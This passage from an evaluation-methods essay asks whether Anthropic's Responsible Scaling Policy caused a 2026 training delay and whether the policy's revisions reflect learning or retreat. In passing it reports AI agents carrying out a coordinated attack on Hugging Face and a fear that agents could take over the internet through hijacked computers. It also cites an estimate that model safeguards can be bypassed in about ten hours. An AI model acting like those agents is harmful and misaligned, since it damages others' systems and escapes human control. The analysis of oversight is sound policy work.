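| 2. Write the theory of change | State each link and what could break it. | Trace a path from the automated-research threshold to a new start date. |
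| 3. Gather existing evidence | Look for evidence on every link and every other cause. | Read the policy, Amodei's essays and press reports. |
| 4. Assemble the contribution story | State the claim and find its weakest link. | Ask whether anything in the policy led managers to wait. |
| 5. Gather new evidence | Concentrate on the weak links. | Seek records of who set the conditions for training, and why. |
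| 6. Revise the story | Strengthen, weaken or drop the claim. If the evidence is still weak, return to step 5. | Rewrite the claim to fit what the evidence supports. |

The European Commission describes an earlier version with seven steps. The additional step is to review the theory's logic before collecting evidence. An evaluator who finds large gaps at that stage can still decide the study isn't worth continuing.

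Contribution analysis doesn't specify what kind of evidence an evaluator needs. Befani and Mayne therefore suggest that its last two steps use the hoop and smoking-gun tests from process tracing.

### Grading the other causes

Mayne's fourth condition requires the evaluator to take every other influence and either show that it made no significant difference or include it in the contribution story. It helps to grade each influence. The following definitions of the grades are a suggestion and not part of Mayne's method.

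- A *primary* cause accounts for most of the decision. Without it, the company would probably have done something quite different.
- A *supporting* cause made the decision easier, earlier or larger, but would probably not have produced it without a primary cause.
- A *negligible* cause could disappear and leave the decision much the same.

Befani and Mayne point out that confirming that an intervention mattered does not show whether another factor did too. Each cause therefore needs its own test, and a decision can have two primary causes. If the evidence about a cause is missing, its grade should be "unresolved".

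### What Anthropic delayed and what it continued

The announcement covered several decisions, which some reports conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from Amodei's essay saying that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. An evaluator who relied on the first account would trace the wrong decision.

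Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is also building restricted computing clusters for sensitive models and replacing outside software with its own.

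Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that block misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches slipped as a result. Separately, the company limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

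### Whether the policy required any of this

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2, so it was in force when the company made the announcement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do once it meets the automated-research threshold. The plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests, better internal attacks on its own filters, and risk reports with outside review. None of them requires Anthropic to delay a training run. Declaring the threshold met in August would have brought extra work and perhaps a compulsory outside review, but no automatic delay, so fear of a delay is a poor explanation for why Anthropic did not do so.

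An appendix does contain a promise to delay, which applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development as needed until it can. The first condition plausibly held in November, but the second probably did not, since Amodei wrote in the same announcement that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

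Anthropic might privately have thought its lead was larger. If so, the clause could have applied, and Amodei would have had a reason to present the delay as voluntary, since admitting an obligation would invite people to enforce it. Internal estimates of rivals' progress would help settle this.

Outside the appendix's scenarios, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The November decision fits that statement well, but the statement does not require it. The 2025 version, which Anthropic described as a commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, might have required the same delay.

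| What Anthropic did | Closest text in version 3.4 | Did the policy require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | The conditional promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead | Probably not |
| Began a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | The plans for automated research, which include no waiting period | Apparently not |
| Paused general release of new frontier models | A plan to keep filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones | Probably not, unless the filters had become weaker than the originals |
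| Limited employees' use of a frontier model | A rule that a senior official approves relevant deployment decisions | Only if that official refused approval |

An evaluator would also have to check Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. This links a written rule to a slowdown, a link that seems to be missing at Anthropic, though it doesn't prove that the framework changed OpenAI's decision.

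### The other possible causes

#### Leaders' convictions

Amodei (2026) had made the case for slowing down two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, similar but more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

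He defined "pacing" as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and have outsiders confirm it. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use the extra time. The reasons for the November delay closely match this argument, and he published it before the decision, so he can't have made it up afterwards to justify the delay.

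The match isn't perfect. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own, but said that industry-wide limits on progress would need coordination. By November, the company had slowed one of its training runs without waiting for others. Something may have changed in between, or the start of the next run may have been the first good opportunity to act.

Employees were also pressing for restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI had already paused some training by early September, and Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw those pauses as a direct result of a letter about pacing. A commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI wrote that next time the companies should act "proactively", before anyone loses control of a model. Amodei used the same word for the November delay. The shared word is weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence at best, but it is a reason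 to ask whether Anthropic's staff proposed the delay before executives adopted it.

#### Security needs and rivals' plans

A company with very valuable model weights has reason to protect them whatever its policy requires. Constantin reported that Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can infer little from that number about how serious the issues were, but it shows that there was a lot of work to do. The policy also covers security, so an evaluator needs to find out whether it led Anthropic to do the work or merely described work Anthropic would have done anyway.

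A company loses less by delaying when its rivals are delaying too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. If that run was still on hold in November, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting.

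#### Government, outside assessors and lawsuits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence seems to have had little to do with the training delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the accord called for industry-wide steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, but he doesn't credit it with the delay.

The prospect of new legislation is a better candidate for the cause of the delay. A company that wants Congress to slow everyone down is more persuasive if it has already slowed itself. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked Congress for five kinds of AI regulation, and he said Anthropic's actions showed belief in those principles. Power in Washington was also about to shift after the midterm elections.

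METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up may have strengthened the case for waiting, but Amodei had already reached a similar view in September. METR would deserve more credit if its staff had identified a specific problem with the next training run.

Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to show that it took care. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument in the November essay that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care. But there is no public sign that a particular lawsuit influenced the training schedule. The law may have mattered more by discouraging a joint delay. In September Amodei called some kinds of coordination between companies "legally challenging", which could help explain why Anthropic acted alone.

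#### Investors and the possibility of no real delay

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale and began trading on November 19, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise came after the decision, so it could not have caused it, although managers may have hoped for a good reaction. The rise may also have had causes other than the announcement. Investors could also have affected when Anthropic announced the delay. If managers had decided on the delay before November 19, lawyers would presumably have asked whether people buying the shares needed to know.

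The company may also have given up very little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might need its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. This is some reassurance, but an evaluator should still ask for the original schedule, because if the November start was never real, there may be no delay to explain.

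The following grades are provisional, since they rest entirely on public evidence.

| Possible cause | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' convictions | Primary | Records showing that executives wanted to start in November and someone else stopped them |
| Security needs | Supporting | A specific weakness that would have stopped the run whatever Amodei believed |
| Slower rivals | Supporting | Evidence that managers expected OpenAI to resume before January |
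| Prospect of legislation | Supporting | A decision that predates any plan for the essay |
| Outside assessments | Supporting | Minutes that mention METR's findings only in passing, or that treat them as decisive |
| White House accord | Negligible | A request from officials to delay training |
| Lawsuits | Negligible | Legal advice that recommended waiting |
| Investors | Negligible for the delay, unresolved for the date of the announcement | A discussion of the share sale in planning documents |
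| Training schedule | Unresolved | A dated plan showing when pretraining was due to begin |

### A first draft and its weakest link

The first version of the contribution story should give the framework a fair chance:

*Anthropic's policy led staff to track how much AI was speeding up AI research. By November the company had concluded that it met the threshold. The policy recommends very strong weight security and alignment at that point. Managers judged that Anthropic fell short on both, so they put off training the next model until January.*

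This is plausible. Anthropic gave better weight security and better alignment as its main reasons for waiting, and the policy's recommendations for the whole industry cover the same two subjects. Under those recommendations, a developer at this threshold should argue that even the best-resourced attackers could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that it has not trained them with dangerous goals.

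Of the six links from a written threshold to a changed decision, the first three seem to hold: Anthropic wrote a threshold, assessed itself against it and declared the result. The last two hold if we accept Amodei's account that managers took on a real cost and moved the start date. The fourth link, where the policy is supposed to require something, is the weakest. The draft's case for it rests on the assumption that managers treated a recommendation as a rule.

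Amodei's essay suggests a different origin for the decision. He describes the company's actions as first steps toward voluntarily following "this framework", by which he means his proposed principles for legislation, not the scaling policy. An evaluator who searched the essay for "framework" could easily mistake this for evidence that the policy influenced the decision.

The paragraph that announces the delay doesn't mention the policy either. Suppose the company had a 50% chance of leaving it out if the policy was a necessary part of the decision, since companies like to credit their policies, and an 85% chance if it wasn't. If we start from even odds, the omission lowers the probability that the policy was necessary to about 37%. Both percentages are invented, but with any reasonable choice of numbers this evidence counts slightly against the draft.

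The fifth step is to look for evidence about the weak link, and most of it would be inside the company:

- The document that sets the "higher standard" for training would show where the standard came from. If it quotes the policy's recommendations, the first draft becomes much stronger.
- The policy assigns a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant development decisions. A record of that officer refusing to approve a November start would be close to a smoking gun.
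- Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the policy requires, may contain a security deadline that the company was about to miss.
- Messages from September to November may show who first proposed a January start, and what reason they gave.

### The rewritten story

Until someone sees those records, the public evidence supports only a weaker version:

*Amodei's belief that AI capabilities were advancing faster than safety was the primary cause of the delay. Weaknesses in security gave Anthropic a use for the extra time, and slower rivals probably made waiting cheaper. The scaling policy does not appear to have required the delay. It may have helped by making Anthropic measure how fast AI was accelerating its research and set public goals for security and alignment. No public evidence shows that the company would have started sooner without it.*

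Under Mayne's four conditions, the framework's role is plausible, and Anthropic carried out the assessment the policy requires. But nobody has confirmed the link between the policy and the decision, and several other causes are hard to separate from one another. The framework's grade should therefore be "possibly supporting", though a critic could reasonably call its contribution negligible.

The release pause needs a separate analysis because the policy is more likely to have contributed to it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system for attacking the filters.

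By the end of November, Amodei was saying that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. If the automated attacks exposed the weakness, a goal set under the policy helped cause the pause. An evaluator would want to see which attacks worked, when managers learned of them, and whether the bug bounty program had already found the same problem. The filters that worried Amodei may have been for cyberattacks and not for weapons, which would make this causal path less convincing.

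The policy seems to have contributed least to the 14-day wait. Its plans for automated research include no waiting period, while Amodei proposes a longer version of the same rule in his outline for a federal law.

### A contribution can be large and its effect small

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks it will postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

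Amodei compared the delay with the lead that one company typically has over another, while Lifland estimated when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A late pretraining run delays that date less if other research continues in the meantime. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the forecasting model predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The model's uncertainty is wide, so these figures are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

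None of this helps to decide whether the scaling policy contributed to the delay, because a framework could be the main reason for a delay that makes almost no difference. The two- to three-day estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights or to fix a serious flaw in its next model's training, the benefit could be much larger than a few days.

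Dividing the six weeks among the causes would also be a mistake. If the delay needed both Amodei's conviction and the policy, removing either would eliminate all six weeks, so crediting each with the weeks that depended on it would give a total of twelve. The evaluator can still ask how much longer the policy made the delay. If managers would have waited four weeks without the policy and waited six with it, the policy added two. Showing this would require evidence that someone rejected a shorter plan because of the policy.

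### How the method can find no contribution

One criticism of contribution analysis is that it nearly always finds a contribution. The evaluator starts with a theory in which the framework works, collects evidence for each link, and then needs to show only that the framework was one cause among several. Anthropic's policy discusses weight theft, alignment, automated research, misuse filters and outside review, so almost any cautious decision the company made in 2026 would match something in it. A match is therefore very weak evidence that the policy influenced a decision, because it would probably exist even if nobody had consulted the policy.

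The remedy is to decide which other causes to consider, and what would count as failure, before looking at the new evidence. Befani and Mayne illustrate this with an invented program that trains teachers to support girls' education. After two years, girls' test scores have risen, but a garment factory that used to employ girls may also have closed.

If the training helped, many teachers must have received it, and few girls should be complaining about their teachers. If the factory's closure helped, the factory must actually have closed, it must have employed many girls, and those girls must have gained free time instead of taking other work. The evaluator rules out any cause that fails its test, and can end the evaluation if that cause is the training.

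For the November delay, an evaluator could agree in advance with Anthropic, and preferably with a critic of the company, that the claim of a contribution fails if the records show any of the following:

- Anthropic had no real plan to begin pretraining in November.
- The people who set the new standard for training did not use the policy, its recommendations or the Roadmap.
- Managers had already settled on a January start before anyone raised the threshold or any other part of the policy.
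- Managers had a separate reason that would have delayed the run for just as long.

The last condition would show that the policy made no difference to the date, but the policy could still have been part of what happened, as with the chip shortage. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether to test the claim that the policy changed the date or the claim that it played a part.

Anthropic might not agree to such a test, since it could lose credit for its policy and would have to open its planning records. An outside evaluator can still publish the conditions before asking for access. This would be too late for the public evidence, because anyone grading the causes today already knows what Amodei said about them, but not for the minutes, schedules and messages that outsiders haven't seen.

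## Judging whether a revised commitment reflects learning or retreat

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by revising it before it applies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In November, it declared that AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research, which might have required a pause under the old promise. Anthropic did not violate the policy in force that month. An evaluator therefore has to examine the revision itself as a decision and ask why the company made it.

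A revision reflects learning if the company found that the commitment did little for safety, or did harm. It is a retreat if the company still thought the commitment useful but no longer wanted the burden of keeping it. To tell them apart, an evaluator would like to know whether the company would have made the same change if keeping the commitment had been no burden. Nobody can observe that, but the answers to five questions give indirect evidence.

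### Five questions about a revision

| Question | Answer that fits both readings | Answer that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Was the clause about to apply? | Yes. Companies discover a clause's flaws, and feel its cost, when they prepare to comply. | No. A company has little reason to retreat from a clause that won't cost it anything for years. |
| Did the reason exist before the cost appeared? | The reason and the cost appeared together. | A document from when the clause was still cheap gives the same reason, which favors learning. |
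| Did the company announce the change? | Yes, if the commitment was too famous to drop quietly. | The company weakened the clause and said nothing, which favors retreat. |
| Did it put anything of equal force in its place? | It added something useful but weaker. | A new rule that could also stop a launch favors learning. No replacement favors retreat. |
| Did it later honor the replacement? | It kept promises that cost little. | It kept one at real cost, which favors learning, or dropped one when the cost arrived, which favors retreat. |

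Suspicious timing, which critics often stress, is weaker evidence of retreat than it looks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of retreats and 60% of revisions that reflect learning come shortly before a clause would apply. Such timing would then raise the odds of retreat rather than learning by a factor of only 1.5.

A company may also leave a change unannounced without meaning to hide it. Zhu takes two theories from research on organizations. In the first, the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they worked on, so they miss changes of every kind. In the second, a company displays rules that differ from what it does, and it leaves out unwelcome changes. Companies more often left out changes that weakened their commitments than changes that strengthened them, which fits the second theory better, but that pattern can't show why a particular company left out a particular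 change.

Whether the company kept the replacement is the most informative question, but an evaluator may have to wait months for the answer.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced its old policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on February 24. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe the main changes in their analysis for GovAI. The codes below are the ones Zhu uses for commitments, but Zhu did not assign them here.

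| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such commitment | Removed |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A standard Anthropic would have to meet at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry | Relocated |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds. The lower was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. | One threshold, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one | Weakened |
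| Cyber operations | A capability under "active assessment" | No mention | Removed |
| Risk Reports | None | A public assessment of all released models, and some internal ones, every three to six months | Added |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments | Added |

The wording about pausing comes from the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, so version 3.0 mostly loosened promises about future models.

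### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he takes significant responsibility for the change and says he is glad about it.

His first reason is that the old policy set a goal Anthropic could not reach. People generally understood the policy to require protection from state-backed attackers once models crossed the higher thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that this would happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

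Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. His admission of pressure deserves more weight than his reassurance, because a company gains little by disclosing that it had a motive to misjudge its models.

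Finally, he argues that pausing alone would do little good. There may be a long period in which a company can neither show that its model is safe nor persuade others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position for nine months with ASL-3. It had added the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but even a well-funded randomized trial had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in those circumstances would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

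These reasons are hard to sort into learning or retreat. Karnofsky objects that the pause would hurt Anthropic a great deal and make the world little safer, so the harm to Anthropic is part of his argument. If pausing had done the company no harm, he would have had much less reason to drop the promise. His complaint about distorted risk assessment also depends on that harm, since nobody would have felt pressure to avoid a harmless declaration.

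An evaluator can check a prediction that follows from that complaint. Version 3.0 removed most of the penalty for declaring a threshold crossed, so Anthropic should have become more candid. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's public statement about research speed in August 2026 left out the doubts in its private report, and it should have been franker if fear of a compulsory pause had been the main source of pressure. But by November, Anthropic had declared the threshold met.

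### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky credits the old policy with one clear success. He believes Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests largely because of the policy. Many busy teams then had to cooperate to make the filters work. Engineers built them into the product, other staff handled complaints about blocked questions and requests for exemptions, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same filters.

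This is new evidence on whether Anthropic would have had safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4 without its policy. The earlier process tracing put the probability that the policy was necessary at 54–70%, taking into account that the filtering method already existed as research before the launch. If Karnofsky is right, the policy was also part of the reason for that research.

But he is not a neutral witness, because he helped invent scaling policies and uses this success to argue that public embarrassment motivates a company well enough without the threat of a pause. If he were 1.5 times as likely to write this when it was true as when it was false, the estimate would rise to about 64–78%.

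He also describes staff discussions that outsiders rarely see. When someone proposed changing the filters or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update to the ASL-3 report. The need to explain changes could plausibly affect decisions, and an evaluator could look for messages containing this argument and check whether the proposals failed.

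Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes large files such as model weights harder to steal. It may also have drawn effort away from routine improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic could probably have met that version without the data limits.

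A commenter on Karnofsky's post doubts that the filters achieved much. The commenter estimates that getting past any model's safeguards takes about ten hours of work, and considers that a minor obstacle for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. However, the commenter says they spent only about five hours on the question. If the estimate is right, the policy changed what Anthropic built without making an attack much harder.

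### The dispute over the escape clause

Defenders of version 3.0 point out that the old pause commitment was never absolute, since scaling policies had escape clauses from the start. METR's 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested that a company might continue rather than pause if rivals' behavior created unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its employees, board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

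Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The changelog that Anthropic reprints in version 3.4 lists many of the October 2024 changes but not this one. An evaluator would check the announcement from that month before coding the change as silent.

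Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Karnofsky makes a similar point but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

The commenter reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. The commenter had told them that this level of security was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it, but most of them dismissed the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise counts a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned.

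The escape clause allowed Anthropic to keep training under the old policy in some circumstances, but that doesn't show those circumstances existed in February 2026. Anthropic justifies the new approach by describing a situation in which one developer pauses while others advance without strong protections, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". Using the clause would also have required Anthropic to make a claim about a particular rival and appeal to the government, and it avoided both by rewriting the policy.

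Karnofsky considered waiting to revise the commitment until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two conflicting plans, and partly because other companies might conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. That is a reasonable argument for revising early, but if Anthropic had used the clause, outsiders would have had a dated claim to check.

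### Applying the questions to version 3.0

At least one of the old clauses was about to apply. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. The company had already promised similar reports for its most capable models and published one that day. Dropping the requirement therefore spared it little work, so the timing is not a strong sign of retreat for this clause.

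The pause commitment might have applied within nine months. On November 10, Anthropic cited expected progress in declaring that it had met the successor to the higher research threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, describes that model as probably below the threshold. The old threshold depended on what a model could do, so Anthropic might have argued that no model had crossed it yet. Even so, it would have been much closer to a compulsory pause than it had expected in February.

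The main reason for dropping the pause was stated before the commitment became burdensome. In 2023, when no model was near a threshold, METR described the danger of careful companies slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared. By then Anthropic was preparing to protect its next model under ASL-3, so the old policy was already becoming harder to follow, but its hardest requirements were still some way off. A proposal from that month would be good evidence of learning, but the public has only his later account.

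Outsiders had also predicted a revision. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard these policies "once they become inconvenient". Their prediction came true, but Karnofsky's account would also lead one to expect a revision in early 2026.

Anthropic announced that it was dropping the pause commitment but left many smaller changes unclear. It apparently gave no reason for removing cyber operations from its framework. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the timing is odd, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview over cyber risks less than two months later. The old text set no threshold and promised only to assess the danger, so removing it lifted little obligation from Anthropic. Still, the lack of a stated reason makes this the hardest of the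 changes to defend as learning.

Version 3.0 contains no commitment as strong as the old pause, and Anthropic can release a model even if it misses every Roadmap goal. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic started with strong safeguards under the old policy and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and must add stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard when the cost is comparable.

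Karnofsky disputes that this makes the new policy weaker in practice. He thinks the old one worked because everyone at the company knew its goals were public and had the leaders' support. He compares the Roadmap to trying for a personal best in a race instead of a world record, since a runner goes faster with a target within reach. That could be true of safeguards Anthropic wants to build, but it is less convincing for a model the company badly wants to release.

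Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they considered it better for Anthropic to admit that than to retain a promise it would not fulfill. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why the company goes ahead.

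But they thought Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. A company that had only learned that pausing alone was a bad idea could still have made those promises, so their absence is some evidence of retreat.

### Which replacements Anthropic kept

Anthropic keeps an archive of completed and changed Roadmap goals. The results below go up to October 19, 2026, and the company assessed its own work in almost every case.

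| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a second Risk Report | Late August 2026 | Kept. It appeared on August 14. |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Kept, or a day late. Anthropic had chosen two by April 2. |
| Study how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards against misuse | April 1 | Kept. Anthropic finished the report on March 29. |
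| List what extreme security would require | May 15, later moved to September 30 | Mostly kept by the new date, but with little work on physical security |
| Publish proposals for AI regulation | July 1 | Kept, or up to a week late. Anthropic counted it as done by July 8. |
| Find ways around its own weapons filters as well as outside researchers do | January 1, 2027 | Kept early |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution, its published account of how its models should behave | October 1 | Partly kept, then retired on October 19 |

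Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes to the scaling policy since February. METR reviewed only one section of each of the first two reports, but Anthropic says it is working toward full external review. Full review will be required when a report both covers a model past the research threshold and is significantly redacted.

The work on filters produced the most measurable result. Anthropic tested its automated attacker on eight questions against three generations of filters, for 24 combinations. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the competitions with human researchers took weeks or months.

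The data study may have led to a costlier decision. In May, Anthropic decided not to set another Roadmap goal on the subject, but said the study was part of the reason it had begun a major project to change how it retained data for certain future models. The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, which Anthropic said was costly, followed in June. This is the best public sign that the replacements affect what Anthropic does. Managers might have wanted the data anyway, so an evaluator would need to read the study and find out whether anyone had proposed the change before the study.

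The retired goal suggests retreat. Anthropic had promised to thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models, and it admits doing less than it intended. It also stopped running one of the promised checks on training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That is a good reason to drop the check, but it doesn't explain the shortfall in testing. Three weeks after retiring the goal, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. The measures it had planned for that point include systematic alignment assessments, with attempts to fool its own auditing methods.

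Anthropic has also been more cautious than its revised policy requires. For example, it paused general releases in November. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe this sort of policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. The November measures don't clearly contradict him, since the policy probably did not require them.

Anthropic seems to have learned that it could not reach the highest security standards in time, and to have retreated from its promise to pause until it reached them. The retreat may still have been wise. It matters to the evaluator mainly because it makes any later pause harder to attribute to the policy.

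### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. Two of the revisions changed what counts as crossing the research threshold, and both probably made it harder to cross.

The threshold in version 3.0 could have meant that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Version 3.1, in April, specified the pace of progress, a stricter test because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results. Version 3.4, effective July 8, added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect research that keeps accelerating itself, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

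The July change came a week before the cutoff date for the August Risk Report. METR thought the models covered by that report had plausibly crossed the threshold already. A company trying to avoid declaring the threshold met might have made the same change. But Anthropic described the change, gave a coherent reason for it and published a redline. Four months later it declared the stricter threshold met, which would have been unlikely if the change had been meant to avoid a declaration.

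Among the other revisions, version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 weakened internal oversight, since Anthropic now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The company said that as it grew, some material was too sensitive to share so widely.

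Version 3.3 changed the rules on when Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a new model. It took effect seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and critics say the company published that model's analysis late. The current rules take account of analysis in a system card, and an evaluator should use the redline to check whether the old rules did too. If they didn't, Anthropic relaxed a requirement soon after critics accused the company of missing it.

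Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 and still listed version 3.4 as current, so it had not changed the policy's text when it met the research threshold, delayed a training run and paused releases.

### When a commitment moves to another document

A company can weaken a policy without abandoning its commitments if it moves them elsewhere. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's SB 53, is a useful test because companies can be penalized under that law for breaking their frameworks, so a promise moved there intact would become stronger.

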